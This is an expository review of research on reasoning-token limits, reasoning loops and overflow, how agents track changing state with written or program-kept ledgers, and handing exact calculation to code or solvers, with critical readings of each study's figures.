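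DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with its chain of thought limited to half its usual length and 53% when told not to reason. At 30% of the usual length, the scores were 7% and 47%. Gemini scored 17% with a tenth of its usual chain and 67% with no reasoning. Grok was the exception, scoring 83% with a tenth of its usual chain. The reported scores are all consistent with a test of 30 problems, the number in one year's AIME. If that was the test size, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 16 problems without reasoning and 5 with the half-length chain. That difference is large, but smaller ones in the study could be due to chance.

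Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain misleads the model because it introduces quantities and premises without resolving them. Their results don't establish this, because a response that ends without an answer also scores zero, and Su and colleagues don't report how many failures were of that kind. Only the prompt enforced the condition without reasoning, and Ariel and colleagues found that models often write out their working when asked not to. DeepSeek's score of 53% on AIME in that condition makes it likely that it did so here.

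In some models, accuracy held up better with code than with prose when tokens were cut. Gemini scored 43% in code with 30% of its usual tokens and 47% with 50%, but 0% in comments at both limits. At 30%, Grok scored 90% in either form and 80% when it could mix them. Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete code keeps more of its meaning. Half a loop still shows that something has to repeat, and each line can mostly be understood on its own, whereas prose that stops before its conclusion may give no sign of what the conclusion was.

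They did not test that explanation, and their scoring method suggests a simpler one. In the code conditions, the answer came from running the program. A program cut off mid-loop won't run, but a model may finish a short program well before its response would normally end, and the computer can then do all the remaining calculation, whereas prose has to contain every step. The percentages are also relative to each form's usual length, so half the tokens for code and half for comments may be quite different amounts.

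### Limits, requests and actual use

A high limit need not mean a high bill. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking off and changed only the limit:

| Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 51.55% | 235.0 |
| 512 | 91.96% | 286.3 |
| 1,024 | 93.25% | 290.4 |
| 2,048 | 93.25% | 290.7 |
| 4,096 | 93.18% | 293.3 |

In a separate comparison on 512 of the questions, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 on all 1,319 questions changed seven answers, correcting none and making one right answer wrong. Average use rose by only 2.9 tokens, or about 3,800 over the whole test, which two or three very long responses would account for.

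Nie and colleagues got 87.5% accuracy from the same model on the same questions with a 256-token limit, because its responses in their test averaged only 146 tokens. How much a limit reduces accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

Asking a model for shorter reasoning controls length much less reliably than a fixed limit does. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B to think for at most 256 tokens, it used 433 on average. It used 667 when asked for at most 512, and 735 when asked for at most 1,024. Qwen3-30B-A3B also exceeded the smallest request and fell short of the largest. Accuracy on these easy problems stayed roughly level in both models as the requested length increased.

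Settings in a provider's interface may not do much better. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave models short decision problems with three different ceilings on thinking tokens, and recorded what they used on average:

| Model | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
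| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within all three limits and never came near the two higher ones. OpenAI's models accept only an effort level, so the service relaying the requests converted the limits into levels, and all three had practically the same effect. Nothing enforced the limits for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which exceeded 1,024 tokens in 79% and 52% of their responses, respectively. A study that compares limits of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens without reporting actual use may therefore be comparing two nearly identical conditions.

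Anthropic's documentation distinguishes targets for thinking from strict limits on output. *Extended thinking* describes the thinking budget on older models as a target that actual use may miss. Newer models have no such budget. According to *Adaptive thinking*, the effort level guides how much Claude thinks without guaranteeing a number of tokens, and only the limit on the whole response is strict. Only a strict limit therefore guarantees a maximum number of tokens, but it may cut off the response before the answer.

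### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Even with a generous limit, a model can run out of tokens before it answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of programming tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and task set, more than half the responses reached the limit while the model was still reasoning and had written no answer.

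Overflow was rare on short, simple functions and common on competition problems. Several models also overflowed often when asked to find which input would make a short function return a given result, even though the answer was only a few tokens long, so long programs were not the only cause. In the Qwen3 family, overflow fell sharply from the 8-billion to the 32-billion-parameter model, which is further evidence that larger models are not more likely to overflow.

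Twist and colleagues found that 94% of overflowed responses ended in a loop. They counted a loop when the reasoning ended with the same text repeated at least three times over at least 2,000 characters. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens but still gave an answer, 99% had no loop. Repetition is therefore a far better reason than length for stopping a response early.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found loops in both open and closed models. It reports that models attend mostly to the most recent text, so once that text repeats, more repetition becomes the most likely continuation. Randomness in picking tokens can break the loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that every model it tested looped when tokens were picked with little or no randomness. In that setting, the small OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems,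 while its larger teacher model barely looped. Twist and colleagues used no randomness, so their overflow rates may be higher than those in ordinary use.

Turning thinking off prevents overflow but can greatly reduce accuracy. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B scored 25 points lower on one set of competition problems and 30 points lower on another. Asking for at most 8,000 reasoning tokens had little effect on most models. It lowered the share of responses over that length from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B, but raised it for OpenReason-7B.

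Using a program to stop the reasoning at a set point and make the model answer worked better. It raised CodeReason-7B's average accuracy by almost 20 points. OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning. Twist and colleagues picked the best stopping point for each model after seeing the results, so a user choosing one in advance should expect smaller gains.

For Llama-R1-8B, the best stopping point cut tokens per correct answer from about 300,000 to 61,000. The higher figure exaggerates typical token use because Twist and colleagues calculated the ratio for each of six task sets and averaged the results, so task sets with hardly any correct answers dominate the average. The model averaged about 15,000 tokens and was right about 29% of the time, which gives roughly 52,000 tokens per correct answer.

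### Telling a cut-off answer from a reasoning failure

A low score looks the same whether a model reasoned badly or ran out of tokens. The audit *Same question, different history* (2026) reports that GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time, because its reasoning kept exhausting the output limit. With reasoning off, it gave one about 95% of the time. Scoring the incomplete answers as they stood would have measured the effect of the audit's output limit.

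The first check is whether the response ended on its own. OpenAI marks a cut-off response as "incomplete" and gives the output limit as the reason, and Anthropic returns a similar stop reason. Verma recommends reporting the share of cut-off responses next to every score and raising the limit until that share is close to zero.

If many responses are cut off, rerunning them with a higher limit shows whether the limit caused the errors. Of 200 AIME problems that Oladri and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model, 43.5% were still unfinished at 10,000 tokens. Only 11.5% of those were right, compared with 96.5% of the finished ones. Some of the unfinished chains might have succeeded with more tokens, but others were probably loops that would have failed at any limit. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models reasoned indefinitely on some prompts, so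 the evaluators forced them to stop at 32,000 tokens.

The position of the first mistake can also settle the question, as it largely did in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models had hit limits on solution length.

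The reply's first calculation wrongly assumed that models wrote down the position of every disc after every move. The corrected version accepts that most models failed well before reaching their output limits, and argues instead that they abbreviated long answers. But with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Running out of tokens or abbreviating the answer would remove the end of the list of moves, so neither explains a wrong move near the beginning. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), allowed 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and found no cut-off responses.

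The reply's other observation, that the same models could write a short, correct program to solve the puzzle, still stands. The program used the right method, so the failure was in carrying it out move by move in text.

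## Keeping track of a changing situation: written notes against program-kept records

A model solving the Tower of Hanoi move by move has to know where every disc is after each move. Many practical tasks also require keeping track of changes. An agent (a model that works through a task by making one tool call after another) has to know which files it has edited, which orders it has refunded and which steps of a plan the customer has cancelled. The text usually contains this information, but the current status of one item may depend on several events scattered through a long transcript.

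Ledger-style prompting has the model write out the current state before each step. Alternatively, a program can update a record of the state whenever something happens and put the updated record in the model's prompt.

### One record kept two ways

Suppose an agent works with four files. At the start, beta and gamma are locked, and alpha and report are unlocked. The agent then receives three announcements, each naming a file whose lock status has flipped but not giving the new status. Suppose it also skips the last entry in its notes.

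| Announcement | What the model writes | What the program puts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gamma flipped | alpha unlocked, beta locked, gamma unlocked, report unlocked | The same line |
| beta flipped | alpha unlocked, beta unlocked, gamma unlocked, report unlocked | The same line |
| gamma flipped | Nothing | alpha unlocked, beta unlocked, gamma locked, report unlocked |

The model's entry for gamma was correct when written but is now wrong, and nothing in the text marks it as outdated. The program has overwritten its own entry for gamma.

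At about four characters per token, each line is roughly 15 tokens. A model that wrote all three lines would use 45 output tokens, plus 45 input tokens to reread its earlier lines on the second and third turns. If input costs a sixth as much as output, the total is equivalent to 45 + 45/6 = 52.5 output tokens. A program that supplies only the latest line on each turn adds 45 input tokens and no output, which is equivalent to 7.5 output tokens. If it leaves the old copies in the transcript, the figure doubles to 15.

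The model could save tokens by writing only the changes, about 10 output tokens in total. But the text would then contain both "gamma unlocked" and "gamma locked", and the model would have to use the later one.

Models differ in how well they can track a changing situation in written notes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models that are now old, reports that GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could follow a series of updates by writing intermediate states. GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost track after a certain number of updates.

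### Fresh reasoning and old notes

A written ledger might help because the model works out the state again at each step, or because it can still read the earlier entries. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separated these two explanations in a task much like the example. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, leave locked files alone and finish with one particular file locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces only the file's name. The full history of events and commands stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out which files are locked.

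The study tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on and off, and varied how much of the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. The violation rate is the share of move or delete attempts that targeted a locked file.

| Reasoning before each command | Earlier reasoning kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | None | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | All of it | 1.4% | 3.4% |

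Fresh reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's violations by 20.9 points. Keeping the old reasoning as well cut them by another 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The agent's rate of complete success rose from 44% to 76%, so it didn't reduce violations by doing less.

The improvement takes many tokens. Without reasoning, a command is at most 12 tokens long. When Qwen3-8B reasoned afresh each turn without notes, it wrote about 8,300 characters (roughly 2,100 tokens) per turn. When its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt as notes, it wrote only about 900 tokens per turn. Over eight turns, keeping the notes would save about 9,400 output tokens but add about 25,000 input tokens, because the model rereads them. If output tokens are priced at six times input tokens, keeping the notes would be roughly 30% cheaper, though it hardly changed the violation rate. In episodes twice as long, it also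 reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Outdated notes are riskier when the model doesn't reason again. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points at which Qwen3-8B's last note correctly listed a file as unlocked, then told the model that the file's lock had flipped. The model moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with the notes in the prompt, compared with 10 when they were removed. Notes that were still correct had the opposite effect, reducing unsafe moves from 19 to 3 in another set of 75.

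Fresh reasoning reduced the unsafe moves from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file had been flipped earlier in the episode, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its position, as in "Event after command 4", and explaining that each was a separate event halved the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. These changes are easy to add to any prompt that reports repeated changes, although they made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

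### An accurate table still leaves violations

If working out the state were the only difficulty, supplying the correct state should remove most violations. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved points for each model and varied what came just before the command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
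| Filler dots, as many as the tokens of its own reasoning | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

These rates are not comparable with those from the full episodes, because the saved points all came from the third turn or later of episodes played with reasoning on. In these results, filler had no measurable effect. The accurate table reduced violations per attempt, but Qwen3-8B made more than twice as many attempts, so total violations rose from 21 to 32.

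In Qwen3-8B's full episodes without reasoning, 106 of the 112 violations on log files involved files whose last stated value was "locked" and had not changed since. The model tried to move these files even though the correct value was in the text, so much of the failure has nothing to do with memory. Reasoning seems to help partly by connecting the fact that a file is locked with the rule against moving it.

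This is good evidence against relying on a displayed record alone when a model acts immediately. It is weaker evidence about models that read the record and then reason, because the test with the table did not let the model reason first. The table also raised Qwen3-8B's attempts on unlocked files from 22 to 69, a benefit that the violation rate does not show. Attempts to move locked files did no damage because the file system rejects them. An agent that issues refunds needs a similar external check.

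### Recording and checking in customer service

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to customer-service agents. When the agent looks up an order or a reservation, a program stores the result in a ledger under a fixed name, such as the order number, with its fields intact. The program adds the whole ledger to the prompt before each model call. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, code compares the action with the ledger and the company's rules. The code then allows the action, blocks it, or returns it with a reason so that the agent can revise it.

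In one test, a simulated customer returns a $989.70 tablet and wants the refund on a Mastercard, and the agent agrees. But the stored order shows the customer paid with a gift card, and the rules allow refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The program stops the refund and gives the reason. Once the customer accepts the gift card, the agent resubmits the refund and it goes through.

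Uddin and colleagues compared this arrangement with an ordinary agent on airline, retail, telecom and telehealth tasks. The single-attempt success rate rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, 4.7 for GLM-5 and 7.3 for MiniMax M2.5. The share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose by 5.6 to 8.3 points. The gains were largest in retail, where MiniMax's single-attempt rate rose from 33.6% to 58.1%.

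All three models scored lower on single attempts at the telecom tasks, with Kimi falling from 90.8% to 76.5%. In these tasks the customer can also change the state, and the ledger reflects a change only after the agent looks the record up again. An outdated ledger is therefore one possible cause, but the study doesn't test it. In nearly all the remaining telecom failures, the agent never took a necessary action, and a check on proposed actions can't add a missing one.

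The study doesn't test the ledger and the check separately. Telehealth comes closest to a test of the ledger alone, because the program had no rules to enforce there, so any gain came from the displayed ledger. Single-attempt success rose by 7.5 to 10 points, but on only 20 tasks. The token overhead is also unclear. A comparison with another method lists LedgerAgent's overhead as zero, but Uddin and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the ledger adds text to the prompt. The zero seems to mean that the method needs no extra model calls.

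### Showing the state and stopping repeated work

Coding agents offer a better test of the separate parts. In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a ledger that records which parts of each file the agent has read, what it has edited and which commands it has run. Each file has a counter that goes up with every edit, so the program can check whether the file has changed since the agent read it.

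At the end of the prompt, the ledger adds a short summary of what the agent has read, with marks on anything that may be out of date. Each new summary replaces the previous one. The ledger also checks each command before it runs. If the agent asks to read something that has not changed and is still in its context, the program points to the earlier output instead of running the command. If the agent reruns a test without editing anything, the program runs the test but adds a warning.

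The researchers tested the whole system and each half on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Version | GPT-5 mini: solved | Input tokens | Cost | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ledger | 281 | 131.7M | $23.60 | 379 | 616.7M | $34.31 |
| Summary only | 320 | 106.2M | $16.09 | 385 | 336.4M | $25.71 |
| Command check only | 321 | 149.7M | $15.67 | 402 | 589.2M | $30.80 |
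| Both | 321 | 110.7M | $16.78 | 405 | 289.4M | $23.39 |

Using GPT-5 mini, the agent with the full ledger solved 40 more problems than the ordinary agent, with 15.9% fewer input tokens. It solved 59 problems that the ordinary agent had failed, but failed 19 that the ordinary agent had solved.

Wang and colleagues credit the command check with most of the gain in solved problems. That conclusion rests on MiniMax alone, since the two halves differed by one problem with GPT-5 mini. Even with MiniMax, the gap between 385 and 402 solved problems is 3.4 points. Each score comes from a single run and has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the difference could be chance.

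The token savings are much clearer. They come from the summary, which cut input tokens by 19% for GPT-5 mini and 45% for MiniMax, whereas the command check alone increased GPT-5 mini's input by 14%. The version with only the command check was still the cheapest for GPT-5 mini because more of its input came from the cache.

Displaying state worked far better here than in the file-lock task. One likely reason is that both coding models reasoned at high effort before acting. The records also serve different purposes, since an agent breaks a rule if it overlooks a lock but wastes a command if it overlooks an entry in the coding task. The command check mostly prevents waste, so its results provide little evidence about blocking harmful actions.

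### Written, shown and enforced in the same task

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. A user gives the agent a procurement plan of 10 or 15 steps, some of which depend on others, and then asks for the steps out of order over 44 turns. Midway, the user cancels a step. Some requests are traps, such as a new work order for a finished step when the plan allows each step only once. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every required step exactly once and no others.

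The main model was Qwen3-235B without reasoning, and each figure covers 128 episodes. The token figures are for the harder 15-step plans.

| How the state reaches the agent | Success, 10 steps | Success, 15 steps | Prompt tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 50% | about 130,000 |
| Accurate checklist, latest copy only | 52% | 46% | 127,000 |
| Accurate checklist, old copies left in | 55% | 59% | 215,000 |
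| Ledger that the agent writes | 70% | 79% | 326,000 |
| Instruction for the current request | 84% | 87% | 108,000 |
| Instruction, with forbidden actions blocked | 98% | 98% | 108,000 |

In the last two versions, a program keeps the state and gives the agent the conclusions that follow from it, for example that a step is already done and must not be repeated. The program uses a small model call to match each request to a step, and these calls add at most about 10,000 tokens per episode.

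As in the file-lock task, showing the agent an accurate record did not always prevent mistakes. In one episode, the agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then ordered it again.

The agent's own ledger did better than the accurate checklist, even though nobody verified its entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a state affects a model's behaviour more than reading one. A further test, in which the researchers replayed trap requests, fits this explanation. When they erased the agent's record of completing the step, the agent repeated it 79% of the time, compared with 21% when the record was intact. Keeping the record and adding the accurate checklist lowered the rate only from 21% to 10%. The ledger's lead is less certain than it looks in the table, because its advantage over the single-copy checklist was not significant under a more lenient scoring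 that ignores work-order numbers inside a refusal.

No published study seems to compare a written ledger with a program-kept one at equal token use. On the 15-step plans, blocking forbidden actions had a success rate 19 points higher than the written ledger and used about a third as many prompt tokens, so equalizing token use is very unlikely to reverse that result on this task. The written ledger beat the displayed checklist by 20 points but used 50% more prompt tokens, so either could do better if both used the same number.

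The 98% is also due more to the program than to the model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an agent that had no memory and tried to carry out every request would succeed 99% of the time with the same block in place.

Reasoning narrows the differences between the methods. With reasoning, the transcript alone reached 80% on the 10-step plans and 63% on the 15-step plans. The checklist reached 80% and 88%, instructions 88% and 95%, and blocking 95% and 93%. A model that reasons can evidently make much better use of a displayed record, at least on the longer plans. The token figures cover only the runs without reasoning, so they don't show whether reasoning or a program uses fewer tokens for the same accuracy.

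*Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence, from questions that require an agent to combine video, audio and web pages. With the same models, tools and step limit, the agent scored 81.4% with a structured ledger, 68.3% with a running prose summary and 60.3% with the raw history. But a separate model call checks each new piece of evidence before it enters the ledger, and the system withholds its answer while essential evidence is missing. These checks, rather than the form of the record, may account for some of the ledger's 13-point lead over the summary.

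### Where a program's record fails

A program can enforce only what it has recorded correctly. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, the program matched about 2% of the requests to the wrong step. On the 64 episodes they reran, success fell from 100% to 78% with blocking and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. The rewording did not affect success with the transcript or the checklist, because the agent read the requests itself when using those methods. In another test, adding an average of just under one error per episode to the program's record reduced success to 72%.

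Blocking can also fail when the rules depend on judgement. On PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when a postponed task is due. Qwen3-235B scored 77% when it could see the record, and 70% to 72% when the program gave it instructions, with or without blocking its actions. A smaller Qwen model scored 63% with the transcript alone, but 55% when the program blocked actions it classified as premature. Most of the blocked actions were in fact due.

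Some information never enters the record. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory for facts that change between sessions. A language model proposes the facts, and fixed rules determine which value is current. For example, if a user mentions that a service runs on PostgreSQL 14 and an old project document lists version 12, the rules keep version 14 because they rank the user's statements above documents. When a migration log later shows version 16, the rules make that the current value and keep 14 for questions about earlier dates.

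On questions about synthetic histories of coding work, accuracy was 90.9% with this ledger and 82.1% when the model received the whole history. The ledger supplied 17 tokens per question instead of 1,069. On a fresh set of histories, its lead shrank from 8.8 points to 4.9. The researchers wrote these histories to follow the same order of trust as their rules, which favours the ledger.

On 210 questions about long personal chats, accuracy was 41.0% with the ledger alone and 74.8% with the whole history. Most of these questions concern a single detail that the model never extracted as a fact. With the ledger alone, accuracy was 3% on questions about what the assistant had said, because the ledger's rules never accept the assistant as a source.

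Mem0, a memory system in which the model decides when to replace a stored fact, showed the opposite pattern, correctly answering 71.0% of the questions about personal chats but only 66.8% of those about coding. Its updates overwrite the old value, so it got 27 of 93 questions about earlier dates right, compared with 69 for the rule-based ledger. The two systems also extract and look up facts differently, so the rules alone may not explain the gap.

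To supply the missing details, Islam and colleagues added the five most relevant passages of raw conversation to the ledger's facts. Accuracy on the personal chats rose to 74.8%, the same as with the whole history, using 1,087 tokens per question instead of 108,447. Building the ledger costs about 5 cents per history. Each question then costs about 0.2 cents instead of 4.4, so the ledger is cheaper from the second question on.

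## Handing exact calculation to code and tools

The programs in the previous section recorded what had happened, and some blocked wrong actions, but the model still worked out most steps itself. The model can also write a program or a tool call and leave the calculation to the machine that executes it.

To count the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 that are divisible by 7 but not by 3, a model can write a one-line program that tests each number and returns 952. If the model misreads the condition as "divisible by 7 or 3", the program will still run, but it will return 4,285.

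In the simplest version, the model writes one program, and the program's output is the answer. In a tool loop, the result goes back into the prompt, so the model can react to an error message or an implausible number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models in 2023 and found that they beat a plain chain of thought on arithmetic. A year later, the 34-billion-parameter ToRA-Code scored 50.8% on MATH with tools, compared with 42.5% for GPT-4 with a chain of thought.

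### Written steps against an exact solver

Guo and colleagues argue that written reasoning breaks down beyond a certain number of exact steps, however the model is trained, and that a tool then becomes necessary.

In the main task, a model receives a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and must put them in a target order by repeatedly swapping two neighbours. A puzzle's depth, the smallest number of swaps that solves it, ranges from 5 to 60. Four other artificial tasks involve simple state machines, long arithmetic, logic circuits and the values of variables in a Python program. Three more tasks come from practical benchmarks: locating bugs in software, navigating websites and writing database queries that join several tables.

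Twelve models attempted the tasks, first with a free-form chain of thought and then with access to an exact solver. The solver uses breadth-first search, which tries every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it finds the target. The table shows the four main models. The "horizon" is the depth at which accuracy without the solver falls to 50%.

| Model | Swapping puzzles: written | With solver | Horizon | Software bugs: written | With solver | Horizon |
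|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% | 22 | 24.1% | 86.4% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% | 27 | 29.6% | 91.2% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% | 29 | 34.2% | 90.8% | 26 |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 94.2% | 31 | 36.8% | 92.7% | 28 |

Written reasoning was right 24% to 42% of the time, and the solver raised accuracy to 86% to 94%. The claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps is the range of horizons in the table.

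### How errors add up

The theory behind the limit starts from the chance of a mistake at step i, which Guo and colleagues assume rises in a straight line:

ε(i) = ε₀ + γ × i / L

Here ε₀ is a base error rate, γ sets how fast errors increase, and L is the number of steps over which the model keeps a usable record of its own work. L is about 150 for GPT-4o and is unrelated to the size of its context window (128,000 tokens).

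To be right after m steps, the model must get every one of them right, so the probability is (1 − ε(1)) × (1 − ε(2)) × … × (1 − ε(m)). Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the error rates. The ε₀ terms add up to mε₀, and 1 + 2 + … + m is m(m + 1)/2, which gives the bound:

P ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150. The chance of an error is therefore 2.1% at the first step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each later step. The last column assumes instead that it stays at 2%.

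| Steps | Chance of error at the last step | Bound on accuracy | Bound if errors stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 77.5% | 81.9% |
| 22 | 4.2% | 50.0% | 64.4% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 34.5% | 54.9% |
| 50 | 7.0% | 10.3% | 36.8% |

Guo and colleagues measured 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30, very close to the formula's predictions. But they estimated ε₀ and γ from the measured results, so the match shows that the curve has a suitable shape but doesn't confirm the theory behind it. The formula also depends on γ and L only through the ratio γ/L. Doubling both would produce the same curve, so accuracy alone can't show that L measures anything real.

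Accuracy falls gradually as depth increases, and the horizon is the depth at which it reaches 50%, an arbitrary threshold. By the same formula, someone who needed GPT-4o to be right 90% of the time could trust it for only four steps.

The bound also assumes that a single error ruins the answer, so a model that reliably corrected its mistakes could exceed it. The formula Wu and colleagues used to explain why accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues reinterpret this pattern as a limit on tracking.

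### More steps needed is not more words written

Guo and colleagues say extended reasoning causes the failures, but their main graph can't show this because depth is a property of the puzzle. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps gives the model more chances to make a mistake than one that needs 10, regardless of how many words the model writes. In the table above, accuracy drops from 81.9% to 54.9% between 10 and 30 steps even when every step is equally reliable.

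Two of the other conditions are more informative because they change the amount of writing on the same puzzles. When the researchers limited the reasoning to the length of the shortest solution, accuracy rose by about 6 points, from 28.3% to 34.2% for GPT-4o and from 42.1% to 48.3% for o3-mini. Excess length may have reduced accuracy, but the limit also hints at when the puzzle should be finished. When the researchers told the models to take as many steps as needed, accuracy rose by a point or less. If extra text reduced accuracy, this instruction should have lowered it, unless the models ignored it.

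So these results suggest that length does modest harm at most. The solver added 52 to 62 points, and most of that gain must come from something other than using fewer words.

### What the solver did, and what it cost

The solver chose the moves as well as keeping track of the list, so the comparison can't separate bad planning from bad tracking. One of the paper's examples shows a planning error, though it is meant to illustrate a tracking error. The model has the list 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, swaps the second and third items, and correctly writes 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. Its mistake was choosing a swap that took the list further from the target.

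A fairer test would have the model write its own program. That should be easy for these puzzles, because repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left always gives a shortest solution. It is much harder to see how a breadth-first search would help find a bug in Django, a large web framework that the paper uses as an example. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their exact solver gives an upper limit on the benefit of delegation.

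Even with the exact solver, the two smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scored only 78.3% and 76.1%. The solver makes no mistakes, so the models must have failed to call it, given it the wrong puzzle or misreported its result. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver also fell, from 94.2% on puzzles of up to 10 steps to 82.3% on those of more than 50.

In the study, GPT-4o used 1,847 tokens and 12.3 seconds per problem with written reasoning, and 312 tokens and 3.1 seconds with the solver. Each correct answer cost 8.9 cents with written reasoning and 2.1 cents with the solver. Multiplying these figures by accuracy gives a cost per attempt of about 2.5 cents and 1.9 cents, so most of the saving per correct answer comes from GPT-4o's higher accuracy with the solver.

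The figures don't include the work of building a solver for each kind of task. The solver's running time is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues say that breadth-first search solves the puzzles in under a tenth of a second. That is plausible for 8 items, which have 40,320 possible orders, but 16 items have about 21 trillion, far too many for a plain search to cover in that time.

Some of the paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. Averaging GPT-4o's reported accuracy across the depth ranges, weighted by the number of puzzles in each, gives about 42% for written reasoning, not the reported 28.3%. The same calculation gives 91% for the solver, close to the reported 89.7%. The solver is ahead either way, but it's unclear whether its lead is 61 points or closer to 49.

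### Is the limit built into the models?

Tools become necessary only if the limit comes from the transformer's design, so that no training could remove it. The evidence for such a limit is weak.

A second theorem in the paper limits how many different states a model's attention can distinguish. For GPT-4o, the limit is about 11,275 bits. Following 16 items through 50 swaps takes about 2,212 bits, even if the model has to store every intermediate order. The paper itself says that this task fits within the limit, but its proof that training can't help beyond the horizon assumes that deeper tasks exceed it.

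The training experiment is more informative, though small. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 of the shortest possible solutions. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on puzzles of up to 10 steps, but by only 0.2 points on those of more than 40. So 5,000 examples weren't enough to improve one small model much on long puzzles. The researchers say that larger models and datasets are needed to tell whether the model lacked capacity or data.

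The horizon also grew with the number and size of a model's attention heads, the parts that draw information from earlier text. But that comparison covers only four models, two with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion or slightly more, so almost anything that increases with model size would show the same pattern.

The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the range of 19 to 31 steps describes models that are at least a year old. Current models may exceed that range, since the two models with the longest horizons in the table, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the two trained to reason at length. Liu's counting tasks also suggest this, because more thinking let Gemini models handle much larger answers.

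### Programs that misread the table

Swapping puzzles suit a program unusually well because their rules are exact and short. Tables in scientific papers are messier. For *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 371 questions about tables from recent papers, mostly on artificial intelligence, and gave models the tables in their original LaTeX typesetting code. A typical question is which language is hardest for a certain speech model, and for which other models the hardest language is different. Answering it requires finding the right rows, averaging scores over several settings and comparing the results model by model.

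DeepSeek-V3.2, with its thinking mode off, answered 69.3% of the questions correctly in prose and 36.1% when it had to write a Python program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.0% with programs, and two models that specialize in code scored about 20%, but none of those three has a matching prose result.

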